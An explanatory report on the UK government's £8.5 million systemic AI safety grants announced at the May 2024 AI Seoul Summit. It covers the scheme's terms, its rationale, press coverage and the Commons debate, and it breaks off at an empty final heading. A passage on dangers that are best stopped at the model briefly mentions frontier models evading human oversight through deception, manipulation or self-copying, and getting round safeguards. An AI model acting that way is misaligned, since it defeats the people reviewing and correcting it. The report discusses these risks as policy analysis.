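# The UK's announcement of systemic AI safety grants at the AI Seoul Summit, May 2024

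## What the government announced in Seoul

On 22 May 2024, the final day of the AI Seoul Summit, UK Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan announced up to £8.5 million in grants for research on "systemic AI safety". Such research aims to protect society's institutions, systems and infrastructure from the risks of AI in use, and goes beyond changes to the AI models themselves. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI, or "the Institute"), a government research body, would run the scheme. According to the government's press release that day, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, researchers would study how to protect society from risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks, and how to harness benefits such as higher productivity.

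The government gave one example of work that would qualify: research into how to limit faked pictures and false information through changes to the platforms where they circulate, instead of changes to the models that produce them. Until then, the Institute had mainly worked on model-level safety, which means work on the model itself, such as testing it for dangerous abilities or adding safeguards to it.

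### The Institute before the announcement

The Institute was a little over six months old. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had launched it on 2 November 2023, at the close of the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration at the summit that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. The Institute's task, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to test new frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, before and after release. Its first staff came from the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up earlier in 2023, and the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on as chair of the Institute.

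The UK government's founding paper for the Institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which Donelan presented to Parliament, set out its remit. The Institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, drive basic research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies, universities and the public. It had no power to regulate and no say over whether a company released a model, and its evaluations would not certify any system as safe.

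This plan included "societal impacts" as one of four priorities for the early evaluations, alongside misuse, the strength of safeguards and loss of human control. The Institute planned to study effects on democracy, trust in institutions and discrimination, in part by collecting usage data and incident reports after a model's release. It also expected to convene outside researchers. The Seoul grants therefore had some basis in the founding paper, but the paper nearly always started from an AI system and what it might do, while the grants started from the platforms, services and institutions that have to cope with it.

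By May 2024 the Institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Hogarth wrote in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. The Institute had also tested one frontier model before its release and published Inspect, a free software library for running such tests. Donelan told MPs in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) that she had signed an agreement with the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, on 1 April for the British and American institutes to work together.

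Two days before the grant announcement, the AI Safety Institute released its first public test results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which covers five publicly available language models, anonymised with colour names. On more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions, most of the models did about as well as human specialists. In the cyber tests, the strongest models solved over half of the problems written for high-school students but made little progress on those for university students. Two models, working unsupervised, completed between 20% and 40% of software tasks that take a human expert less than an hour, but no model completed a longer task.

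The safeguards performed worst. When the testers used fairly basic tricks to get round them, every model answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The testers cautioned that model evaluations were "only part of the picture", since people might use the systems in ways that testers had not anticipated.

(The Institute has since changed its name and its home. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office, as it explained in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.)

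### The terms of the scheme

On 22 May, the UK government published the press release and a guidance page for researchers, *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024). The amount of funding appears only in the press release, and the number of grants only on the guidance page.

| | Press release | Guidance page |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to £8.5 million | No figure |
| First grants | No number | Around 20 exploratory or proof-of-concept grants |
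| Later grants | The most promising proposals become longer-term projects and "could receive further funding" | The Institute will invite bids for more substantial proposals |
| Applicants | Based in the UK; public and private sectors | Based in the UK; any field; attached to a host organisation |
| Leaders | Shahar Avin and Christopher Summerfield | Not named |
| Partners | UK Research and Innovation; the Alan Turing Institute | The same |
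| Institutes abroad | The Institute "will aim to collaborate" with them | The Institute "will be collaborating" with them |
| Opening date | None | "In due course" |

The Institute would run the scheme in two stages, first making small awards for exploratory work, which later documents call seed grants, and then holding a second funding round for larger projects. The guidance page promises to invite larger bids in the second stage, but the press release says only that the government may provide more money.

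The UK government listed universities, businesses, civil society organisations and parts of government as possible host organisations, which receive the funds on a researcher's behalf. Teams could include collaborators from abroad if the applicant was based in the UK. Proposals had to address a problem in systemic AI safety directly or improve understanding of the subject, with priority for "concrete, actionable approaches" to significant risks. Officials would meet grant-holders regularly and put them in touch with people inside and outside government, aiming to build a community of researchers in a field that the press release described as still emerging.

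Summerfield and Avin would lead the programme. Summerfield was already one of the Institute's research directors. Avin would join on secondment from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which also announced the move. The centre studies threats that could end or permanently damage human civilisation. According to his University of Cambridge staff profile, Avin's work there includes designing strategies to prevent such risks, through workshops and computer simulations of many interacting actors. He had been co-lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), and had earlier worked at Google. His background is slightly unexpected for a scheme that ministers introduced by citing deepfakes and misinformation, though the first of those reports was about the misuse of AI.

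UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, would help deliver the grants. Neither document explains how the three bodies would share the work. The UK government named no overseas institute as a partner in the grants. Its press release quotes Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, but he spoke about Canada's record on AI governance and did not mention the grants.

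The press release's headline, about breaking new ground in "AI safety testing", is also confusing. The Institute already did testing, and the government explained further down that the new programme would run alongside that work. The *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*, a briefing from the monitoring service Dods Political Intelligence, follows the headline and lists the announcement as funding for "AI Safety Testing Research", although its summary describes the scheme correctly.

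The government did not say when researchers could apply, how large a grant they could ask for, or how the Institute would divide the money between the small early grants and the second funding round. It also did not say over how many years it would spend the £8.5 million, or whether the second round would come out of that sum at all. Applicants could therefore only guess at the size of a grant. If all the money went to 20 first-stage grants, the average would be £425,000. If the Institute held back half for larger projects, the average would fall to £212,500. Both figures could be too high, because the government announced "up to" £8.5 million and set no minimum.

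The title "fast grants" suggested that answers would come soon, and according to the guidance page, the Institute would "shortly" invite proposals. Nearly five months passed before a six-week call for applications opened. A notice for businesses, *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024), is dated 15 October, at the start of the call.

### The sum against the Institute's budget

The day before Donelan announced the £8.5 million in grants, the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* put the Institute's initial funding at £100 million. By that figure, the grants were at most 8.5% of the initial funding.

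The percentage gives a sense of scale, but it is not a share of a budget. Sunak and Donelan had announced the £100 million on 24 April 2023, before the Institute existed, as start-up money for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then the Institute. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* lists other aims besides safety. The taskforce was to spend the money on infrastructure for AI models and on public service procurement, and to encourage wide use of AI across the economy. When the Institute took over the safety research in November 2023, DSIT kept the work on public-sector uses and national capability. Some of the £100 million may therefore never have been meant for the kind of work the Institute does.

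A fair comparison would also set each year's grant spending against that year's budget, and the government had published neither figure. In the founding paper, the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as a yearly amount for the rest of the decade, so long as the Institute could show that it still needed the money, but did not state the amount. It also did not say whether the £8.5 million was new money or came from the Institute's existing funds. Still, the grants were a modest addition to the Institute, which spent mainly on other work.

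### The week of the summit

The grants came near the end of a crowded week.

- Monday 20 May: The Institute announced its first overseas office, in San Francisco, which Landi (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office*, reported that morning as a bid for closer ties with Silicon Valley. It released its model test results the same day, as Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) records, and Donelan and Champagne announced a partnership between the British and Canadian institutes.
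- Tuesday 21 May: Sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under the terms in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each would publish a framework for measuring the risks of its models, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep those risks below set thresholds. At an online session that Sunak chaired with South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, ten countries and the EU agreed to launch a network of AI safety institutes.
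- Wednesday 22 May: Donelan chaired the ministers' session with Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's science minister, and announced the grants. Twenty-seven nations and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which they agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Donelan called the agreements the start of "Phase Two" of the safety agenda.
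- Thursday 23 May: Saqib Bhatti, a junior minister at DSIT, reported on the summit to the House of Commons.

Most of these agreements concerned frontier models and the companies that build them. The grants instead focused on societal resilience, the ability of a society and its services to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm involving AI. Hogarth had already said in the progress report on the Monday that Donelan would announce a programme of this kind.

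Hours after Donelan made her announcement in Seoul, Sunak called a general election for 4 July outside 10 Downing Street. BBC's *Rishi Sunak announces UK general election for Thursday 4 July* puts the confirmation just after 17:00 British time on Wednesday, and DW's *UK's Rishi Sunak calls general election for July 4* (2024) gives the date as 22 May. It was then past one o'clock on Thursday morning in Seoul.

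Hansard (2024), the official record of Parliament, lists Bhatti's statement to the Commons under 23 May, the day after Sunak called the election. In a copy of the debate, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Bhatti begins at 11:12 am, and Chris Bryant, replying for Labour, asks about cyber-security "during the general election campaign". Some accounts reverse this order, including Dods Political Intelligence, which places the election call a few hours after the statement.

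The election call left Parliament two days to finish its business before it stopped sitting on the Friday. Donelan's scheme had a funding limit, two leaders and a web page, but no opening date, and the next government would have to open it.

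## The government's case for protecting society as well as testing models

Donelan explained the reasons for the grants four times in two days. Each time she referred to a second phase of the government's AI safety work, but she did not always mean the same thing by that.

The Technology Secretary began making this case to the PA news agency on Tuesday 21 May (Landi, 2024, *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says*). She said that during phase one, from Bletchley to Seoul, AI had risen up the agenda in many countries and the UK had set up a framework for evaluating models. She said phase two, from Seoul to the next summit, in France, needed to get "safety embedded throughout our society, what I call systemic safety".

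In the UK government's press release the next day, she said that "evaluation systems for AI models" were "now in place", so Phase 2 of her plan "needs to be about making AI safe across the whole of society". Her wording makes it sound as if the testing of models was finished.

Her speech to the summit that Wednesday was more careful than the press release. The Guardian's *Seoul summit showcases UK's progress on trying to make advanced AI safe* (2024) quotes her calling testing a "nascent science", and Dods Political Intelligence reports that she promised to develop it further in Phase 2. "Simultaneously, we must turn our attention to risk mitigation outside these models," she added, according to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024). The speech fits the facts better, since the Institute's first results, two days earlier, had come with a warning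 about how little such tests cover.

By her closing statement, Phase Two covered nearly everything the summit had agreed, and the term referred to a period more than a policy. She said in the UK government's summary of the day that the world would become "more resilient to the risks of AI", but the steps she listed were limits on models. Companies would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work out together where risks become severe. The best-supported reading of the four statements is that she wanted to add work on protecting society to the testing of models. Only the line about evaluation systems being in place suggests a turn away from testing.

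Her partners in the scheme gave their own reasons for backing it. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, spoke of adapting infrastructure to a world "in which AI is embedded in everything we do". This was close to his existing job leading the Institute's work on societal impacts, which Hogarth (2024) had announced in February in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*. Ottoline Leyser, UKRI's chief executive, wanted British institutions to benefit safely from AI and linked the programme to "pro-innovation regulation". Helen Margetts, director of public policy at the Alan Turing Institute, stressed misuse and how AI was changing the information people receive.

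### What "systemic" meant

Researchers had already used the term that Donelan introduced with "what I call". *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) named "systemic safety" as one of four problems for machine-learning research, along with making models robust, monitoring them and aligning them with human aims. There it meant reducing the hazards of deployment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), published the month before the summit, explains it as the safety of the larger context around a deployed system.

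The UK AI Safety Institute gave its own definition of systemic AI safety that autumn, in a set of answers for applicants. *Systemic AI Safety Grants* describes it as an effort to protect societies and their most important infrastructure from present and future risks as AI comes into use, and contrasts it with model safety. The two differ in where people intervene, but both can address the same danger, such as a cyberattack.

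The similar term "systemic risks" made the meaning of "systemic safety" less clear. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which the UK government had published on 17 May and whose secretariat was based in the Institute, used "systemic risks" for such things as disruption to the labour market and inequalities of economic power. According to techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade body, the category also included privacy, copyright and energy use. The government's press release illustrated systemic safety with the spread of fake images to mislead people, but the report classed disinformation as malicious use, not as a systemic risk.

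### From the model to its surroundings

The UK government made its argument most plainly in the guidance for researchers, which starts from the claim that the risks of AI depend on the models and also on "the systems and infrastructure in which they operate". For example, a model that can write a convincing email in the name of a company's finance director will do far less damage at a firm where staff confirm every payment by telephone than at one where they don't.

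The Institute's tests covered only the model. For example, officials can learn something from a cyber test score about what an attacker could do with a model, but nothing about the state of the hospital or bank under attack.

Finally, the government wanted research to start "before more advanced AI models are developed and deployed". In an October 2024 post, the UK AI Safety Institute said it wanted to be ready for continued rapid progress and much wider adoption over the next two to five years. Recent evidence from the United States supports the point about adoption. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is fast becoming integral to running critical infrastructure there, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

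It is hard to dispute that an AI system's surroundings matter, or that the AI Safety Institute's tests left them out, but a separate grants programme is not the only remedy. *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, also finds the testing inadequate. It proposes changing the tests so that the AI Safety Institute evaluates AI systems in particular settings together with each sector's regulators, backed by new legal powers.

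### The research behind the case

The Institute's October post cites eight works. Several are about studying software together with the people and organisations around it. Others, such as Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), are about making a whole system safe. The post also raises the question of how AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might affect one another once many are in use, citing a 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues on the harms of increasingly agentic systems.

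*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the government's argument. It dates from the same month as the announcement, so it is better evidence that these ideas were circulating than of where Donelan got hers. The group of people discussing them was small, though, and The Star quotes the paper's senior author, Markus Anderljung, among the experts at the summit.

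The paper divides measures against AI risk into two groups. "Capability-modifying" measures change which abilities AI systems have and who has access to them. Adaptation measures reduce the harm that follows, taking those abilities and their spread as given. The paper compares this with climate policy, in which governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. It cites an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance.

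They have three reasons for thinking that control of the models will not be enough:

- Training gets cheaper. In 2020 the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Supervising every developer becomes impractical as their number grows, and in the end undesirable, since the rules would reach small firms and perhaps private citizens.
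- Safeguards fail. Some developers leave them out, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can often strip them out cheaply. Weights also leak. Meta's Llama was online a week after the company first offered it to researchers on request.
- Restrictions are blunt. A developer who removes a model's knowledge of virology may hinder a bioterrorist, but will also hinder students and the scientists who fight disease.

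The paper also exposes a weak point in the government's case. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, works out possible responses, then carries them out and measures whether they work. They call a society resilient if it does this well. Research grants can pay for studying risks and testing responses, but a researcher cannot make a social media company or an electricity network adopt the results. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

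### Fake images and cyberattacks

Bernardi and colleagues use a chain of events that helps explain the government's example of fake images. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, a person uses it, and an initial harm follows, then a wider impact. For instance, a company builds an image generator and the public gains access to it. During an election, somebody uses it to fake a picture of a candidate and posts it. Voters believe the picture, and the result no longer reflects what they want.

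A developer can train the generator to refuse such requests. But image generators were already widely available in May 2024, and someone refused by one could try another. A platform can act on the picture whichever model produced it. The paper suggests that platforms ask for proof that a human is behind each new account, label or remove fakes, and let users attach corrections. Schools and public campaigns can teach people to doubt what they see, and governments can investigate suspected manipulation openly or, in extreme cases, rerun the vote.

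Some fakes will still get past any platform, because people often cannot tell synthetic media from the real thing. Taking down fakes also does nothing about what researchers call the liar's dividend, where a politician dismisses genuine evidence as fake because everyone knows that fakes exist. Records of where a photograph came from would help more with that. The government also separated platforms from models too sharply when it spoke of intervening on platforms "rather than on the AI models", because a platform can look for a hidden watermark in an image only if the developer of the generator has put one there.

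In its October post, the UK AI Safety Institute gave the example of cyberattacks. It explained that its tests of dangerous capabilities show how well a model can support an attack, while research on systemic safety would examine how vulnerable critical infrastructure is and how to make it less so, in part by using frontier AI for defence. An early version of the call for proposals, in ResearchConnect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon*, mentions energy and healthcare systems as things to protect.

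Bernardi and colleagues suggest several forms this protection could take. Operators could get better at detecting intruders and share information about attacks, and AI tools could find and patch security flaws before attackers exploit them. If an attack succeeds anyway, a hospital with backup power can keep running, and a city that has practised restarting its grid will recover sooner. Many of these measures would also help against an attacker who used no AI, and backup power would help in a storm. They are therefore a good investment while it is uncertain what AI will be able to do, but the overlap makes it hard to separate AI safety from ordinary civil protection.

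### Dangers to stop at the model

Adaptation seems poorly suited to some dangers, most clearly AI help with biological weapons. If a model refuses to supply a missing step in making a pathogen, nobody has to detect an outbreak, contain it or treat the sick. Those defences are slow, and even when they work, people may die. Bernardi and colleagues themselves warn that AI may create problems faster than society can respond, and that this is especially serious when the damage is permanent.

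Ministers in Seoul addressed this kind of danger on the day of the grant announcement. The Seoul Ministerial Statement, part of the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), gives two examples of abilities that could make a frontier model a severe risk. One is giving meaningful help to "non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, whether by getting round safeguards, using manipulation and deception, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

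The statement contains no thresholds, but ministers aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit. Computer Weekly's report, *AI Seoul Summit*, notes the lack of specifics and quotes Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who called it "vital" to agree internationally on red lines for AI development.

It is also difficult for society to adapt to AI systems that evade oversight. Bernardi and colleagues propose that people review high-stakes decisions before anyone acts on them, but a system able to deceive its reviewers would defeat that safeguard. The last defence they list is investment in making AI systems act as people wish, which is work on the model rather than adaptation by society.

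This objection shows that protecting society cannot replace protections in the model, but not that thresholds would be enough. The Institute's testers had got past the safeguards of every model they tried. Landi (2024) reported in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* that China took part in the talks but did not sign the statement, but the UK can strengthen its own hospitals without any other country's consent. The ministers also agreed that a risk assessment may consider "the broader system into which an AI model may be integrated".

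The Institute replied that the two kinds of work go together. It told applicants in *Systemic AI Safety Grants* that investing in both would let it tackle the problem "from different interconnected fronts". This seems right. Tests before release can show hospitals and power companies what to prepare for, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release their frontier systems in stages to give society more time to prepare. The argument is less helpful for setting a budget, because money and skilled people that go to one kind of work are not available for the other.

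### Breadth and neglect

Setting priorities within systemic safety is harder still. The UK AI Safety Institute called the scope of the grants "deliberately broad" and listed the economy, critical national infrastructure, education, media, law and health. The government had promised to favour work on "significant" risks, but there is no common measure for comparing a risk to exam marking with a risk to the electricity supply. People also disagreed about what "safety" meant. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told reporters in Seoul that he had asked everyone he met there what safety meant to them and, according to The Star, he got a different answer from each.

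The Institute's defence was that it did not yet know the priorities and was funding research to identify them. One stated goal was to "crowdsource ideas" about which problems AI would cause, how to measure them and which remedies should come first. It would judge the seed grants partly by whether they identified promising directions for larger ones. That is reasonable for small exploratory awards, though it delays the hard choice of priorities until the second funding round.

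Donelan wanted resilience alongside the testing of models, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have since gone further. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call resilience "the most neglected component today" of society's defences and say that it must become central. They describe alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, as only one part of a broad portfolio. Their essay launches a research organisation that will work on resilience, so they have some interest in calling the subject neglected. Even if resilience is neglected, it may turn out to be a weak defence.

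Much of Kapoor and colleagues' case rests on their forecast that highly capable models will continue to be widely available. If that is right, hospitals, power companies and platforms need defences that hold up against people who already have such models. Protections in the most dangerous models could prevent much of the harm if governments and companies kept those models scarce, even for a few years, but Kapoor and colleagues do not expect that to happen.

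## How the press, Parliament and outside experts responded

The technology and public-sector trade press covered the grants widely on 22 and 23 May 2024, and nearly every outlet worked from the government's press release. Few people outside government commented on them. MPs discussed the Seoul summit for more than half an hour on 23 May without mentioning the grants. That week's debate was about whether AI companies should face binding rules, and most critics focused on the companies' voluntary promises.

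### The news reports

Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* was the fullest of the immediate reports. It explained that the scheme would widen the Institute's remit to include AI's effects on society, and it covered the grants alongside the Institute's test results, the Seoul Declaration and the companies' safety commitments. It noted that nobody had yet set the red lines on which those commitments depended. This is useful context, but it isn't reporting on the grants themselves. The article quotes only Donelan and Summerfield.

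TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, published on 24 May, counted the grants among the summit's four main results. It also gave the clearest explanation of "systemic", saying that researchers would intervene in the society around AI systems "rather than the systems themselves". Its writer, Fiona Jackson, had evidently looked beyond the press release, as the article includes a figure of around 20 grants and examples such as limiting the side effects of AI systems that act on their own on social media.

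Computing's *UK announces £8.5m grant 'to push boundaries of AI safety research'* kept close to the official wording but added a statement from the Institute, which expected to give successful applicants computing resources and access to experts, and wanted applying to be "fast and easy". Computing also wrote that the Institute had released its test results "last week", and Computer Weekly put the release a week before the grants, but it came only two days before. One outlet may have taken the error from the other, or both may have used the same source.

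The press release caused some confusion about the source of a sentence about bringing safety research "right into the heart of government". In the release, the speaker is Ottoline Leyser of UKRI. Holyrood's *Grant scheme to put AI safety at ‘the heart’ of government*, which takes its headline from the sentence, attributes it to Summerfield, and TechRound attributes a reworded version to Helen Margetts. Government Transformation's *£8.5m of new research funding for AI safety testing* prints it without quotation marks, as if it were the publication's own view. The confusion probably arose because the government had printed its long quotations without quotation marks.

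A cut in UKTN's *UK offers £8.5m for AI safety research grants* distorted the meaning more. Donelan said the aim of Phase 2 was to make AI safe throughout society. UKTN replaced the words about making AI safe with an ellipsis, so she seemed to want to spread AI's opportunities throughout society instead.

UKTN quoted Suzan Sakarya, a security strategy manager at the software company Jamf, who took the grants as evidence of the government's commitment to better AI security and safety "across the board" and praised cooperation between universities, government and business. Her comment was very general. TechRound quoted a manager at another software company, Informatica, but he spoke about generative AI and did not mention the grants.

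There was therefore little independent reporting. The better outlets added background or read a second official document. None of these reports includes criticism of the scheme, or questions about when applications would open or whether the £8.5 million was new money. But the announcement was a small item in a busy week, and Sunak called the election within hours of it.

### Testing, security or society

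The UK government's misleading headline about "AI safety testing" influenced some coverage. Government Transformation repeated the mistake in its own headline, though its article correctly described the grants as running alongside the Institute's tests. It also wrote that the government would offer "£8.5 million grants", which sounds as if each researcher might receive that much. Dods Political Intelligence also followed the official headline, and twice wrote "systematic" instead of "systemic".

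Most outlets avoided the problem. Computer Weekly, Computing and UKTN all wrote "AI safety research" in their headlines. Carter's article for the technology site DIGIT, *UK Putting £8.5M Into Research That Helps Protect Society From AI Risks*, came closest to what the government meant.

More often, coverage misrepresented the grants as spending on security. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government in £8.5m Bid to Tackle AI Cyber-Threats* defined systemic AI safety but went on to discuss attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them. It cited a January warning from the National Cyber Security Centre that malicious use of AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years. It also reported a survey by the compliance company ISMS.online, in which 30% of information security professionals said they had dealt with a deepfake incident in the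 past year.

The magazine's focus on security was fair, since its readers work in the field and the government's leading examples were deepfakes and cyberattacks. But its coverage left out a good deal, including that projects on schools, courts or the labour market might qualify.

*Government offering grants to combat AI security threats* (Horton, 2024), published by Think Digital Partners, misstates the purpose of the grants. It opens by saying they are meant "to improve the security of new AI technologies", which is nearly the reverse of the government's aim of making society more resilient to those technologies. The rest of the article is press release text, but it omits the paragraph that explains systemic AI safety, so it never corrects the error. BusinessCloud made a smaller change, describing the money as funding for "technologies" that protect society, when the government had offered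 it for research of any kind.

These differences could matter because the scheme was meant to attract applicants from every field. A sociologist or hospital manager who saw only the headlines about cyber-threats or testing would have had little reason to read on.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute and other outside experts

Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, gave the most substantial response. In a comment that survives in a reposted news article, she called the money a good start but said it had to lead to a much more substantial programme. She also said that nobody could sufficiently test the safety of AI in a lab.

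Her remark about the lab summarises an argument the Ada Lovelace Institute had published on 17 May, before the announcement. Its researchers had spoken to dozens of people who work on evaluating AI, and concluded that tests of a model cannot establish whether products built on it are safe. Developers can train a model on the test questions, or pick the tests that suit them. A small change to a product after testing may override the safety features the testers examined. Most fundamentally, safety depends on where and how people use a system. A drug regulator can be fairly confident about how patients will take a new medicine, but a test of a general-purpose model provides very little evidence about the safety of an app somebody later builds with it.

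Bennett's organisation and the government largely agreed on this point, and the grants partly addressed the complaint, but not the lack of legal powers. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, three of the four major developers had failed to give the government's testers early access to their latest models, despite promising it. The institute wanted Parliament to let the AI Safety Institute and other regulators demand access to models and training data, and block the release of products that appeared too unsafe. It gave the example of voice cloning, which criminals were already using for widespread fraud.

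It also said that established systems of safety regulation typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and that proper oversight of AI might cost more, so the government might have to charge the industry a levy. At £100 million a year, the £8.5 million would have funded such a system for about a month. Research costs less than enforcement, so the grants may still have been enough for their own purpose, but the comparison suggests how far they were from the kind of oversight Bennett's organisation had in mind.

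Civil society groups and researchers seem to have said little else about the grants. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, described them in one neutral sentence in its newsletter, *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*, and added that applications would open shortly. CSER, the Cambridge centre that Avin was leaving on secondment, restated the press release in its notice. The research trade publication Research Professional News (2024) also covered the grants, but opened its story with the new network of safety institutes.

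The announcement drew little response, although the UK's earlier AI summit had its critics. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions had signed an open letter calling the Bletchley summit "a missed opportunity". But a modest research fund gives campaigners little to oppose, and researchers could not yet apply for it.

Critics in Seoul focused on the promises that sixteen AI companies had made the day before the grants were announced. The Washington Times (2024) reported their view that the summit's voluntary commitments fell far short of what was needed. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, said that "goodwill alone is not sufficient", and Joseph Thacker of the security company AppOmni said he had seen no mention of consequences for a company that broke its word. Bennett objected to companies deciding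 for themselves what was dangerous. Speaking about the companies' commitments rather than the grants, she told The Guardian, "Now you need some teeth to it: you need regulation," a comment TechRepublic also carried.

### The Commons debate

Saqib Bhatti, the junior minister who reported to the Commons on 23 May, did not mention the grants in his opening statement, although his department had announced them the day before. The statement, recorded in the transcript *AI Seoul Summit*, lasted over nine minutes. It covered the Institute's tests and new San Francisco office, the international network, the companies' commitments, the plan for shared risk thresholds and the interim scientific report.

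Chris Bryant, replying for Labour to a statement that covered the whole summit, joked that ChatGPT could have written it. He criticised the summit's voluntary agreements, asking what legal force the risk thresholds would have in the UK and whether the companies developing the most advanced AI were "still marking their own homework". He also asked whether those companies had shared their models with the Institute before release, as Sunak had said they would.

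Bryant said Labour would instead introduce binding rules for the most powerful frontier AI companies. The companies would have to report before training a model above a certain capability level, carry out safety tests and maintain strong information security.

Bhatti accepted that the agreements were voluntary. He said the government would keep leaving AI to existing regulators, which it had given £10 million to build up their expertise, and would "not be afraid to legislate when the time is right". Later in the debate he defended this approach by saying that regulators are closest to their own industries and so can best judge the risks there. He accused Labour of talking about legislation without being able to say what it would contain, and Bryant called back that Labour had just told him.

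Bryant had the stronger case in that exchange, since he had listed his proposals only a few minutes earlier. Bhatti's complaint about a lack of detail was fairer, because Bryant had not said where the threshold would lie or what would happen to a company that ignored it. But Bhatti never answered the question about access to unreleased models.

Several other MPs raised subjects that the grants were supposed to address:

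- John Hayes, a Conservative, said the internet had already blurred the line between truth and fiction, and feared that AI could "alter our very grasp of reality". Bhatti referred him to the Online Safety Act 2023.
- Kirsty Blackman of the Scottish National Party asked for any future rules to mention harm to women and girls, particularly from deepfakes. She also asked for a promise of "regulations, rather than declarations" without another 30-year wait, which was how long she said online safety law had taken. Bhatti would not commit himself.
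- Jim Shannon of the Democratic Unionist Party welcomed efforts against disinformation and wanted cyber-security to be a national priority. Bhatti mentioned new codes of practice for developers and the money for regulators.

The minister, Bhatti, could have mentioned the £8.5 million for research on deepfakes and cyberattacks in answer to any of these questions, but neither he nor anyone else did. The remaining speakers asked about guardrails in general, medical technology and keeping China involved. It is unclear whether Bhatti thought the scheme too minor to mention or forgot it.

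### The select committee's report

The cross-party House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed its report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), on the day of the debate and published it on 28 May. The report's chapter on the Institute also does not mention the grants, although it covers that week's test results and company commitments. The committee may have finished writing before it heard about the scheme, or may have thought that the scheme had little to do with the Institute's main job.

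The committee praised the Institute's staff but was worried about their access to unreleased models, a subject Bhatti had avoided. It cited an April Politico report that only Google DeepMind had let the Institute test a model before release. The committee wanted the government to name any developers that were refusing access and give their reasons.

The committee also called the £10 million for regulators "clearly insufficient". Each of the 14 regulators that the government had asked for AI plans would get an amount equal to about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover if the money were split equally. The committee wanted the next government to provide more and to consider a levy on industry. Its position on legislation was between Bryant's and Bhatti's. It said ministers should be ready to introduce a law if existing powers and voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

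### Research funding and binding rules

The strongest argument for binding rules was that a company expecting to profit from releasing a model has an incentive to judge it safe, and more research does not change that incentive. The best argument for funding research first was that nobody yet knew enough about how AI would affect hospitals, schools or elections to write good rules for them. The two arguments are compatible, and Bennett wanted both binding rules and research funding.

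Labour's proposals would not have replaced the grants. They applied to the few companies that train the most powerful models, and would not have made a power station or a newspaper any less exposed to models already in use. The grants gave nobody any power over those companies.

Whether research could lead to enforceable rules depended on the subject. For fake images on social media, the UK already had the Online Safety Act, which Bhatti described as covering illegal harms whatever technology produced them. A researcher who found a good way to limit such images could take it to Ofcom, the regulator. Even then, Ofcom's ability to act was limited because much misinformation is legal, and the committee was concerned that Ofcom was taking on AI while still putting its new powers under the Act into practice. No British regulator had the power to act on researchers' findings about the release of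 a dangerous frontier model.

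## What was delivered after the announcement

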